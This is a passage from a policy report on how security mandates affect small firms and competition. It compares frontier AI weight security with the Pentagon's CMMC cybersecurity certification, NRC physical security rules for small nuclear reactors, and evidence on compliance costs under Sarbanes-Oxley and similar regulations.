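Companies outside Glasswing waited about two months for a model of the same class, and the public version passed some requests to a weaker model. The companies that develop the strongest models have a more lasting advantage, because they can test their own defenses with a new model before anyone else has it. A newcomer has to use either an open-weight model that is some months behind or a competitor's model, which may mean showing the competitor its code.

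Much of the work of protecting the weights still needs people. Anthropic wants its insider-risk investigators to use Claude to speed up their analysis, but the investigators also have to conduct sensitive interviews and decide whether to believe the answers. A model can compare a candidate's story with public records, but it can't meet a former colleague and notice what they are reluctant to say. If AI replaced all five network analysts and two of the four penetration testers, the team of 45 would shrink to 38, and the 25 custodians, escorts and guards would remain. An AI model also couldn't safely serve as the second person under the two-person rule while developers have to treat their own models as possible insider threats.

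## Cybersecurity certification of US defense contractors and its cost to small suppliers

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how many guards and investigators to hire, but US defense contractors must meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements as a condition of their contracts. The Pentagon checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), one of the closest precedents for a security mandate on AI developers. Congress has told the Pentagon to extend the program to AI. But in July 2026, four months before many contractors would have needed an outside inspection, the Pentagon suspended those inspections because officials thought the cost was driving small suppliers away.

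### From promises to inspections

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of these companies hold "controlled unclassified information," such as the drawings for a weapon part, which isn't secret but isn't public either. A contract clause called DFARS 7012 requires them to protect this information and report cyberattacks. In practice, they have to meet 110 requirements from NIST, the US standards agency, on matters such as two-factor login, staff training and monitoring.

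For years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they met cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet them, with gaps that included weak passwords and missing multifactor login. Some companies that held military data therefore fell short of even SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

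The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to check whether contractors were complying with existing cybersecurity requirements. After complaints about cost and complexity, it cut the number of levels to three and allowed more companies to assess themselves. It published the final rule in October 2024.

Level 1 covers companies that hold only routine contract information. They must meet 15 basic requirements and assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers companies that hold controlled information, and they must meet all 110 requirements. Some may assess themselves, but those with defense-related information need an inspection by an approved private assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to stop skilled and persistent attackers such as foreign states, and government inspectors check compliance.

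The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began in November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II would have brought in private assessors in November 2026, Phase III would have added Level 3 a year later, and Phase IV would have extended it to all covered contracts in November 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later phases of its cybersecurity certification program, as announced in the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that officials also had to remove outside assessments from contracts that already required them. DFARS 7012 and the 110 requirements still apply, but contractors once again attest to their own compliance, apart from some government spot checks.

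A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms to the certification program. Its members include the Small Business Administration, one of the program's main critics, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. New rules could still take years. Summit 7 (2026), a company that sells compliance services, doubts that the Pentagon can finish them before the 2028 election.

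### The government's two sets of cost estimates

The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), estimates what each assessment would cost a company. The Level 1 estimates are annual, and the others cover a three-year cycle.

| Check | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,000 | $49,000 |
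| Level 2, private assessor | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3, government inspectors | over $10,000 | over $40,000 |

These figures cover the cost of proving compliance and exclude the cost of achieving it. At Level 2, only about $31,000 of a small company's bill goes to the assessor, according to CSIS. Most of the rest pays for gathering evidence, writing documents and taking part in the assessment. A larger company pays only about an eighth more than a small one, so the cost is nearly fixed.

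The Pentagon left the cost of meeting the Level 1 and 2 requirements out of its estimate, on the grounds that contractors already had to meet them. It did include the 24 new requirements at Level 3, which it estimated would cost a small company $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year afterward, and a larger company $21.1 million initially and $4.1 million a year afterward. Level 3 security costs much more than a Level 2 check, but its cost also rises much more with company size.

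SBA (2026) estimated that one certification can cost a small company a total of up to $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 with a self-assessment, far more than the Pentagon's estimate for the assessment alone. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which independently represents small firms, had already told the Pentagon that it was underestimating compliance costs.

Part of the disagreement is about which expenses to count. If a company promised years ago to install two-factor login and never did, the Pentagon doesn't count the expense as a cost of CMMC, but the company still has to pay for it. The Pentagon's approach is a reasonable way to measure what the new rule added, though the full cost matters more to a company deciding whether to start selling to the military.

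Judging by the SBA's figures, the suspension also appears to save companies less than readers of the headlines might expect. Replacing an outside assessment with a self-assessment cuts the cost by about $205,000, or roughly a third. Companies still have to pay the other two-thirds because the 110 requirements still apply. A company can save more only by failing to meet them, which the Pentagon is less likely to notice without inspections.

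### What this means for two companies

Imagine a machine shop with 20 employees and $4 million a year in defense revenue, and a manufacturer with 2,000 employees and $400 million. Both need a Level 2 inspection, and the Pentagon's estimates apply to each. (The companies are invented.)

| Cost of the check over three years | 20 employees | 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $105,000 | $118,000 |
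| Per employee | $5,250 | $59 |
| Share of defense revenue | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The small company pays almost 90 times as much relative to revenue, but a cost of 0.9% of revenue is unlikely to drive it out of defense work. If it earns a profit of 8% on that work, the check takes about 11% of the profit. The SBA's total of $593,800 would take 62%, and the owner might reasonably decide that the work was no longer worth doing.

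The decision is easier for a company that does little defense work. If the machine shop earned only $400,000 a year from the military and the rest from carmakers, the SBA's total would equal about half of its defense revenue over three years. It would probably stop selling to the military. CMMC is therefore most likely to discourage commercial firms with a small defense business, which are among the companies the Pentagon most wants to attract.

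A newcomer also has to pay for security before it knows whether it will win a contract. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of winning one that would bring $1 million in profit before security costs. The bid is worth $250,000 on average, which justifies spending $105,000 on security but not $593,800. A rival that already has a compliant network spends almost nothing more to bid. CSIS makes the same point about incumbents, and adds that a contractor whose costs the government reimburses may be able to pass on some of its security spending, while one with a fixed-price contract has to include that spending in its bid.

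The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1 certification. But CSIS reports that main contractors often require Level 2 from their subcontractors in case they need to share controlled information later. This protects the main contractor at the subcontractor's expense. Something similar could happen in AI if cloud companies or big customers required the top security level from every developer they dealt with, regardless of what its models could do.

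### Too few assessors

The SBA warned that about 100 approved assessors would have to serve more than 120,000 small businesses. This comparison overstates the shortage, because the 100 are organizations that each employ several assessors, and many of the businesses could have assessed themselves. According to GAO, there were 92 such organizations and 633 certified assessors by December 2025.

There were still far too few assessors. The Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need a private assessor, or 25,500 a year once the program was fully running. If an inspection takes three assessors two weeks (an illustrative assumption), 633 assessors can complete about 5,300 a year, a fifth of what the program would need. The gap would have been smaller at first, because Phase II applied mainly to new contracts. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host,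 2026) cites experts who say the program needs thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees.

A shortage of assessors hurts small companies more than large ones. If the assessor's fee doubled, the machine shop's inspection would cost 30% more, which it might be able to afford. A six-month wait could be much worse, because a company that needs a certificate can't win new work until it has one. A company that fails its inspection also has to pay for another. ExecutiveGov cites a price of $40,000 for a practice inspection at Level 2.

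The Pentagon could have exempted contractors waiting for inspection, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine a program meant to verify companies' claims. The Pentagon had agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan for problems like the assessor shortage, but four months later it suspended the inspections.

### Renting a compliant system

A small contractor can reduce its costs by keeping controlled information in a few places. If only five of a machine shop's 20 employees need to see military drawings, the shop can give those five a separate system and keep everyone else's computers out of the inspection. At $3,000 a year per protected user, that would save $45,000 a year.

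A small supplier can also rent a system for protecting controlled information. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, says more than 3,000 small and medium-sized contractors use its products for this. Like a cloud company serving AI developers, PreVeil can spread its design costs over all its customers. The government offers contractors some free security services.

A contractor that rents a system still has to train its staff, lock its doors and show an inspector that it uses the system correctly. Encrypted email also can't protect a computer-controlled lathe that has to read the drawing. Summit 7 argues that the Pentagon should have certified service providers and let their customers inherit the result, as an earlier version of the program allowed. Instead, thousands of customers have to document much the same arrangement separately. Summit 7 would benefit from the change,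 but its argument makes sense. If 1,000 companies each spend $20,000 describing the same system, they spend $20 million on something that one inspection could largely settle.

To reduce the burden, CSIS suggests that the Pentagon label less information as controlled and discourage main contractors from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 would do. It also proposes ten-year loans for certification costs, which the government could forgive if the company performed well. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can pay for CMMC compliance.

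### Did CMMC drive suppliers out?

The number of small defense suppliers was falling long before CMMC. A 2021 GAO review found that 43% fewer small businesses won Pentagon contracts in fiscal year 2020 than in 2011, even though the Pentagon spent more on small businesses overall. Average spending per small supplier must therefore have risen by at least 75%. This is consistent with the Pentagon combining its purchases into fewer, larger contracts, though companies also merge, close or outgrow the official definition of "small." The count leaves out companies that work only as subcontractors.

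CMMC can't explain that decline, because the Pentagon didn't begin phasing it into contracts until November 2025. The older NIST standards, which contractors have had to follow since 2017, might explain a little of it. Their cost could have discouraged some companies toward the end of the period, but most of the period came before 2017.

The SBA says the pressure of CMMC caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving" defense work, but its announcement doesn't give a number or separate the firms that left from those that only considered it. The agency drew on a telephone hotline for complaints about regulation and a tour of manufacturers, which are useful for finding people with a grievance but not for estimating how common it is. When the Pentagon announced the suspension, it cited the SBA's reports as evidence that CMMC was forcing companies out, so the two agencies' statements shouldn't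 count as independent findings.

In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called overly burdensome cybersecurity rules "a barrier to entry." He may be right, but the most expensive check never became a general requirement, so nobody can measure how many companies it would have excluded. Any companies that left did so because of Phase I, a customer's early demands or what they expected to happen next.

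Contractors are divided. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and just over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Critics said the program burdened smaller businesses most. The respondents volunteered and included industry groups as well as contractors, so the result isn't a representative poll of suppliers. Still, support would probably be more lopsided if CMMC were ruining most suppliers.

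MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a compliance company, in which most respondents had a Level 2 certification or were still working toward one. Their spending on cybersecurity had hardly changed. A survey like this mainly reaches companies that stayed in the market, and Redspin's customers are probably more committed than most. The surveys in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) also come from companies that sell compliance products. They suggest that contractors' confidence in their security has grown faster than their ability to demonstrate it, which is a reason to keep outside inspections.

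Congress has asked about the program but has not received a count of the suppliers that left. GAO's 2026 review, which a Senate committee requested, covered only the Pentagon's planning, training and help for small companies. Drafts of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 would have required a strategy for small contractors' CMMC costs by January 2026, according to Defense and Munitions' *Help may be coming for businesses needing CMMC* (2025). A useful study would compare suppliers that handle controlled information with similar ones that don't, before and after November 2025.

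On this evidence, CMMC probably discouraged some small suppliers, especially those with little defense business, but it doesn't account for most of the long decline. That effect isn't enough to show that the inspections were a mistake, since a stolen drawing does the same damage whether it came from a company with 20 employees or 2,000. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, argues against loosening the standard now. Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, led CMMC in its early years and so has a reputation at stake, but is right that the case for checking contractors hasn't weakened since 2019.

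### Section 1513: extending the model to AI

In December 2025, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to tell the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The requirements will cover AI systems and everything used to develop them, including source code, training data, methods and model weights. They will apply to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system, including cloud providers.

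The act tells the Pentagon to build on its existing programs, including CMMC, as far as it can. Security has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which foreign states are most likely to want. These requirements should provide protection similar to that for "national security systems," the government's own computers for intelligence and military operations. Because the tiers are based on risk, a small developer with a frontier model would face the strictest level, while a large company selling the Pentagon a simple translation tool would not.

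Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh how much new requirements would slow AI development against the security risks they would reduce, and to tailor them narrowly to each technology and to what the contractor does with it. The section does not specifically mention competition or small developers. The Pentagon could count the loss of a promising startup as harm to American "technological leadership," which the act requires it to consider, but it would more easily recognize the harm from a rule that slowed the leading developers than from one that kept out a little-known company.

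The section formally applies only to what the Pentagon acquires. Developers that do no defense work can ignore it, as can contractors when they train models they won't sell to the military. In practice, the effect could be wider. If the Pentagon buys access to a developer's main commercial model, the developer would have to protect every copy of the weights, because the same weights serve its other customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the requirements to influence security standards beyond the defense market (*CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

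The act sets no deadline for the requirements. It called only for a progress update to the congressional defense committees by June 16, 2026, which the Pentagon didn't have to publish. Four weeks later, the Pentagon suspended much of CMMC, the program that the AI requirements are supposed to extend. The Pentagon could build on the parts of CMMC that survive or use another program, but the task force's review makes planning harder. CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress to the first contracts. At the same pace, the AI requirements would first appear in contracts in late 2031.

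### How far a parts supplier resembles an AI developer

Security costs that are a burden for a machine shop are tiny for an AI developer. The SBA's figure of $593,800 is 0.06% of a $1 billion computing budget. Security would have to cost that developer about $49 million a year to be as heavy a burden as it is for the 20-person shop. A Level 2 inspection would cost far less than that, but security that can withstand state attackers would probably reach that amount, since its fixed costs alone could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

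The reason for the shortage of inspectors would also be different. A few teams could visit all of the dozen or so frontier developers, but they would have to come from the same small group of specialists that the developers are trying to hire. A CMMC assessor who can confirm that a company uses two-factor login isn't necessarily qualified to judge whether its chips resist tampering.

The Pentagon also has a reason to care about suppliers that leave, because it needs their parts. If a rule kept a new AI developer out of the market, the government could still buy from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and might not notice the loss for years. A supplier that fails CMMC, however, loses one customer and can still make parts for carmakers, just as an AI developer that lost its Pentagon contracts could still train models and sell them to everyone else. CMMC is therefore better evidence about the effects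 of security conditions in government contracts than about the effects of a law that would stop a developer from training.

The experience with self-assessment applies better to frontier AI. Defense contractors were contractually obliged to meet the requirements, yet inspectors still found basic ones unmet. AI developers' security promises are mostly voluntary and involve defenses that are much harder to put in place, so there is at least as much reason to check them.

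A similar suspension would hurt AI developers too. Contractors that prepared early for November 2026 paid for inspections that their competitors now don't need. A machine shop might lose $105,000, but an AI developer that built shielded data centers for a rule the government then withdrew could lose hundreds of millions. That risk gives a small developer a reason to wait until a rule takes effect, even though it can't build such data centers quickly.

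## Guarding small nuclear reactors: scaling physical security to the hazard

American nuclear power plants have had to meet costly security requirements for much longer than defense contractors have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, wrote its rules for large reactors, and companies developing small ones say the same rules would burden them out of proportion to the danger. In response, the NRC is still working on relaxing the rules for reactors that couldn't release much radiation even if an attack succeeded, a condition that a small reactor doesn't automatically meet.

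### The attack a plant must defeat

The rules start from a "design basis threat," the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. It specifies details such as the attackers' number and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The NRC bases it on the methods of terrorist groups and keeps the details secret. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) describes it as an adversary that a plant operator "can reasonably be expected to defend against."

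That leaves out foreign governments. Under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.13, operators don't have to protect their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, because national defense is the government's job. SL5 would require much more of an AI developer, since it assumes the attacker is a leading state.

The main security rule is 10 CFR 73.55, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR). Each operator works out how many armed responders it needs to defeat the design basis threat, with a minimum of ten. These responders must be inside the plant's protected area at all times and can't have other duties that could interfere with responding. The plant also needs an on-site security supervisor and two continuously staffed alarm stations. Other requirements cover bullet-resistant control rooms, barriers against truck bombs and perimeter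 lighting.

Operators test all this in force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach the equipment they would have to destroy to damage the reactor. Every member of every shift takes part in at least one exercise a year, in addition to smaller drills. The exercises are a much tougher check than a CMMC inspection, because a guard force can have its paperwork in order and still fail to stop the attackers.

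### The same guards, a twentieth of the electricity

The minimum of ten responders doesn't depend on how much electricity a plant produces. Adding the supervisor and the two alarm station operators makes 13 posts. Each post takes about 4.9 people to fill around the clock, so the plant needs about 63 people. If each person costs $150,000 a year, as the guards did in the earlier example of an AI site, the total is about $9.5 million a year. The table assumes every reactor runs at full power 90% of the time.

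| | One 1,000 MW reactor | One 50 MW reactor | Twelve 50 MW reactors on one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of guards | $9.5 million | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Yearly output | 7.9 million MWh | 0.39 million MWh | 4.7 million MWh |
| Cost per MWh | $1.20 | $24 | $2 |

If electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, guard pay would equal 2.4% of the large reactor's revenue and 48% of the small one's. The pay and the electricity price are illustrative. Real plants generally have more guards than the minimum, which would raise both costs, but the 20-to-1 ratio would stay the same if both plants had the same number of guards.

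The last column shows that security costs burden small sites more than small reactors. Guarding twelve small reactors with one shared force costs nearly as little per megawatt-hour as guarding a large one, although the bigger site might need a few more guards. A company that wants to put a single small reactor next to a remote mine or a factory can't spread the cost this way.

### Relief for reactors that can do less harm

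In 2011, NRC staff thought the existing rules were adequate for small reactors because a developer could propose alternatives that gave at least equal protection. Developers wanted something more predictable than case-by-case approval. In December 2016, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby group, asked the NRC to write a new rule. Supporters argued that this would make licensing clearer and help advanced reactors compete on cost, according to Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Rulemaking for Physical Security for Advanced Reactors* (2018).

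The commissioners agreed in 2018 and told staff to look for requirements that would matter less for the security of advanced reactors but add a lot to their cost. The resulting proposal, published in August 2024, covered small modular reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and reactors of any size that use another coolant, such as molten salt or gas. A large reactor in the second group could therefore qualify for relief.

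To qualify, an operator would have to show that an attack couldn't cause radiation doses above the limits the NRC already uses to judge serious accidents. The limit is 25 rem, both for someone who spends any two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area and for someone who stays at the edge of a wider zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The average American receives that much in about 40 years. Many advanced designs hold less radioactive material than a large reactor or would release it more slowly, which makes the test easier to pass.

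An operator that passed could choose any of five forms of relief:

- It could have fewer than ten armed responders on site, or none.
- If it had none, it could rely on the police or on armed guards based elsewhere to stop an attack.
- It could delay intruders by means other than walls and fences, such as smoke, irritants or long distances.
- It could put its second alarm station off site, where one station could serve several reactors.
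- That alarm station and its backup power wouldn't need the protection the NRC requires for a plant's most sensitive areas.

The operator would still be responsible for defeating the design basis threat. If the police needed 40 minutes to arrive and stop the attackers, the plant's barriers would have to delay the attackers for at least 40 minutes after the alarm. The operator would also need a backup plan in case a storm or another emergency kept the police away.

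Suppose the 50 MW reactor in the earlier example had no armed responders on site and shared its second alarm station with four other plants. It would need about 11 security staff instead of 63, and their cost would fall from $24 to about $4 per megawatt-hour. Stronger barriers would offset some of that saving.

### From a limited exception to a general rule

The 2024 proposal was soon caught up in a much larger overhaul. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 had already directed the NRC to speed up licensing and develop ways of regulating very small reactors, including their security. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and specifically for security rules with fewer unnecessary burdens. By mid-July 2026, the regulations in force still contained none of the changes proposed in 2024.

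One alternative has become an NRC rule. The agency finished Part 53, a new licensing system for advanced reactors, in March 2026, and it took effect on April 29, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC said the system includes "graded security requirements." Companies that apply under Part 53 can follow either the old security rule or a new one written for plants whose designers consider security from the start. Applicants under the older licensing systems don't have that choice yet.

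The NRC's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would give it to them. It would also remove the ten-responder minimum for all power reactors, including existing ones, and allow a mix of on-site guards and outside responders. An operator that wanted to rely entirely on outside responders would first need the commission's approval. Each guard would have to join a force-on-force exercise only once every three years, though the plant would still hold a full exercise every year.

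The June proposal also uses the radiation test to define three levels of security. An operator would look for "achievable target sets," meaning combinations of equipment that the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy, causing a release above the limits.

| What the analysis finds | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|
| No such combination exists, even if nobody intervenes | Exempt from most of the physical security rule, but not from rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting |
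| None exists as long as staff, alarms or guards do their part | Follow the parts of the rule needed to make sure they do |
| At least one exists | Follow the whole rule |

The NRC estimates that the June proposal would save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year. That total includes savings from changes to drug testing and other matters, and it comes to less than $1 million a year for each of the country's 50 or so nuclear plant sites. The NRC therefore probably doesn't expect existing plants to dismiss most of their guards.

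The proposal was not yet final in late 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed November 23 as the date for the final rule. By September, the date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In late October, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. For now, a small reactor licensed under the older systems needs ten armed responders unless the NRC grants it an exception.

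If the NRC meets its new date, the industry will have waited just over ten years since NEI's request. Anyone designing a small reactor in the meantime had to guess how many guards it would need or spend money applying for exemptions. An AI security rule written around today's largest developers could leave newcomers in the same position for years.

### Would the relief make reactors less safe?

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, has warned since at least 2013 that developers of small reactors want fewer guards to cut costs, and argues that their safety claims are too unproven to justify this. When the NRC asked for comments on its plans in 2019, it received only nine letters. The industry group and the potential applicant who responded supported the idea, while the advocacy group and members of the public opposed it.

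Some of the criticism came from inside the NRC, where a member of the security office formally objected to the draft in 2022. The agency closed the objection without changing the proposal. An NRC document that appears to set out the same objection called the draft a way of "circumventing" existing requirements. It also argued that the draft could unnecessarily burden companies that wanted to use alternatives.

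In 2016, NEI anticipated the charge that its approach would weaken security and said it would continue to provide "high assurance" of protection, the standard in the existing rule. The June 2026 proposal replaces that standard with "reasonable assurance." The commissioners had decided years earlier that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice, but critics could fairly ask why the NRC then needs to change the wording.

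The principle is hard to fault. If attackers could take over a reactor and still not expose its neighbors to a dangerous dose, ten armed responders would mostly be protecting the owner's investment. The critics' stronger objection is that the dose is hard to verify. Few of these designs have a long operating record, so the estimate depends heavily on computer models. Under the 2024 proposal, the operator would have described its analysis in its application, but the NRC wouldn't have had to review and approve the full analysis. The Pentagon's experience with self-assessment suggests that this is risky, particularly when passing the test could save an operator millions of dollars a year.

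Relying on the police is also risky, because neither the NRC nor an operator can make officers attend training, and a small rural department may never have faced a well-armed group. The NRC called this approach "novel" in 2024 and asked the public whether it had adequately addressed the uncertainties.

### What would count as low consequences in AI?

Applied to AI, the same principle would base a model's security requirements on the harm a thief could do with it, as Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to do for the AI it buys. The requirements would be looser for far less capable models, even a large company's, but not for a startup's frontier model.

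The rules for theft of nuclear material are an even closer parallel than those for sabotage, because a thief can use the material elsewhere. In general, the strictest US protections apply to anyone holding at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, regardless of the company's size.

An AI version of the radiation test would have to assume that the thief had the weights and had escaped the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Those safeguards resemble the guards and alarms in the NRC's middle level, except that they stop working once the theft succeeds. Evaluators would therefore need to test the model without those safeguards and give it the tools and extra training that a state could provide.

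A developer might qualify for lighter security requirements by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data. This is somewhat like designing a reactor to hold less radioactive material. But a state could add the missing knowledge to a stolen model, whereas attackers can't easily add fuel to a reactor.

The result would also depend on what other developers had published. Suppose a stolen model would save a state 12 months on a weapons program, but an open-weight model would already save it 11. The theft would save the state only one more month, so expensive protection would achieve little. As open-weight models improve, a developer could relax the security of its older models. Reactors are different, because a leak from one does not make a leak from another less harmful.

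Timing is a bigger problem. Engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a reactor will contain before building it. An AI developer can predict roughly how capable a model will be, but may discover a particular dangerous ability only after training. If the developer waited for test results before building SL5 facilities, the weights would be less secure for years. Some laws sort developers by the computing power used in training, which is known earlier but is only a rough guide to danger. The assessment could also become outdated as people found better ways to use the model. The 2024 reactor proposal would have required operators to revisit their analysis whenever the plant or its outside support changed, and an AI rule would need a similar requirement.

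Even a perfect test would help small AI developers less than it helps small reactors. A safer reactor produces the same electricity as a dangerous one, so relief lets it compete directly with large plants. With AI, the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A model good enough at programming to replace a team of engineers may also be good at breaking into computers. Small developers would often have to sell a weaker product to qualify for relief, which would leave the top of the market to companies that can afford the security.

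A small developer with a frontier model might gain more from the NRC's move away from fixed numbers. If a rule specified the attack developers must defeat and let them choose how, a company with one building, 60 employees and no outside access to its model could save money, because it might need fewer guards and network controls than a large laboratory to protect its weights just as well. The regulator could no longer check security by counting guards, so it would need its own version of a force-on-force exercise, with testers skilled enough to imitate a state.

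## What privacy, audit and other compliance rules did to small firms and competition

The Pentagon has suspended its inspections and the NRC is still rewriting its guard rules, so it is hard to measure how either program affects competition. Economists have better evidence on other costly rules, such as Europe's privacy law and the audits that US law requires of listed companies. Such rules can concentrate a market in three ways: compliance may have a large fixed cost, customers who are unsure what the law allows may switch to suppliers they already know, and incumbents may shape the rules to suit themselves.

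### Why mid-sized firms spend the most

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms did not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as would be expected if compliance were mostly a fixed cost. They used government survey data on the occupations and pay of workers at about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They judged how far each of 19,636 job tasks involved complying with regulations, then estimated what share of its wages each firm spent on such work.

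The share averaged 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that included taxes. It rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, then fell. At its peak, it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The pattern remained when they compared firms in the same industry or state, and even when they compared a firm with itself at different sizes.

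Exemptions can produce this shape. Suppose every firm spends 1% of its payroll on basic rules. Firms with 50 or more employees must also follow extra rules, which cost 0.23% of payroll plus $60,000 a year for a compliance officer. (These numbers are illustrative, with average pay of $50,000.)

| | 20 employees | 500 employees | 20,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $1 million | $25 million | $1 billion |
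| Basic rules | $10,000 | $250,000 | $10 million |
| Extra rules | exempt | $57,500 | $2.3 million |
| Compliance officer | exempt | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of payroll | 1% | 1.47% | 1.24% |

Mid-sized firms have to follow every rule but have few employees to spread the cost over. The smallest firms are exempt from the extra rules, and for the largest firms a compliance officer's salary is a minor expense. Trebbi and colleagues found that regulators exempted small firms from many requirements and that large firms saved money by giving the work to specialists, which supports both parts of this explanation. They found no sign that agencies enforced the rules more leniently for some sizes of firm than for others.

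Their measure probably understates the burden on newcomers. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules, and it covers only existing firms, so it misses companies that regulation kept from starting. It also excludes spending on outside lawyers and auditors, although industry surveys put this at less than a tenth of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing.

An AI developer with a few hundred employees and a frontier model could easily be in the middle firm's position, because a rule based on capability wouldn't exempt it.

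### Staying small to avoid an audit

In the table's example, a firm with 49 employees has a strong reason not to hire a fiftieth, who would add about $66,000 in compliance costs on top of a $50,000 salary. When an unusually large number of firms stay just below a threshold like this, economists call it "bunching". The best evidence of bunching comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Larger companies also need an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The threshold was a public float of $75 million, meaning the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirements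 for companies below it, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses the public float of listed companies, taken from their annual reports for 1993 to 2015. It sorts the companies by float into groups $1 million wide, fits a smooth curve to the groups well away from $75 million, and uses the curve to predict how many companies should be near that line. Before the act, the prediction matched the actual number. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more observations just below the line than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

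Companies had several ways to stay below the exemption threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) compared 806 companies below the threshold with 485 somewhat larger ones. Some of the smaller group invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter used to measure their float under SEC rules. The exemption did economic damage if it led companies to give up worthwhile investments.

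Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, reached a milder conclusion, that companies near a threshold mainly replaced shares with debt to stay below it and didn't change their operations. They then used the bunching of companies just below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. Too much debt is costly, so a company will take on extra debt to avoid a rule only if complying would cost more. For a company with no preference between the two, the extra debt costs as much as the rule would. Using three thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

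That is hard to reconcile with Dharmapala's view that modest bunching casts doubt on claims of heavy costs. The disagreement depends partly on how expensive it is for a company to shrink its float. If shrinking is cheap, so many companies would stay above the line only if the burden were light, but if it is expensive, they might stay there despite a heavy burden. Dharmapala acknowledges this but argues that the accounting evidence suggests shrinking isn't prohibitively expensive.

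### What the audits cost

Audit fees are a more direct measure. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives figures for 2004, the first year of the act's internal-control reports. Among companies worth up to $75 million that filed a report, median audit fees rose from 0.64% of revenue in 2003 to 1.14% in 2004. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, they rose from 0.07% to 0.13%. The small companies' rate was about nine times the large companies' rate in both years, so the act didn't create the disparity. But it raised audit fees by half a percentage point of revenue for small companies, compared with 0.06 points for large ones.

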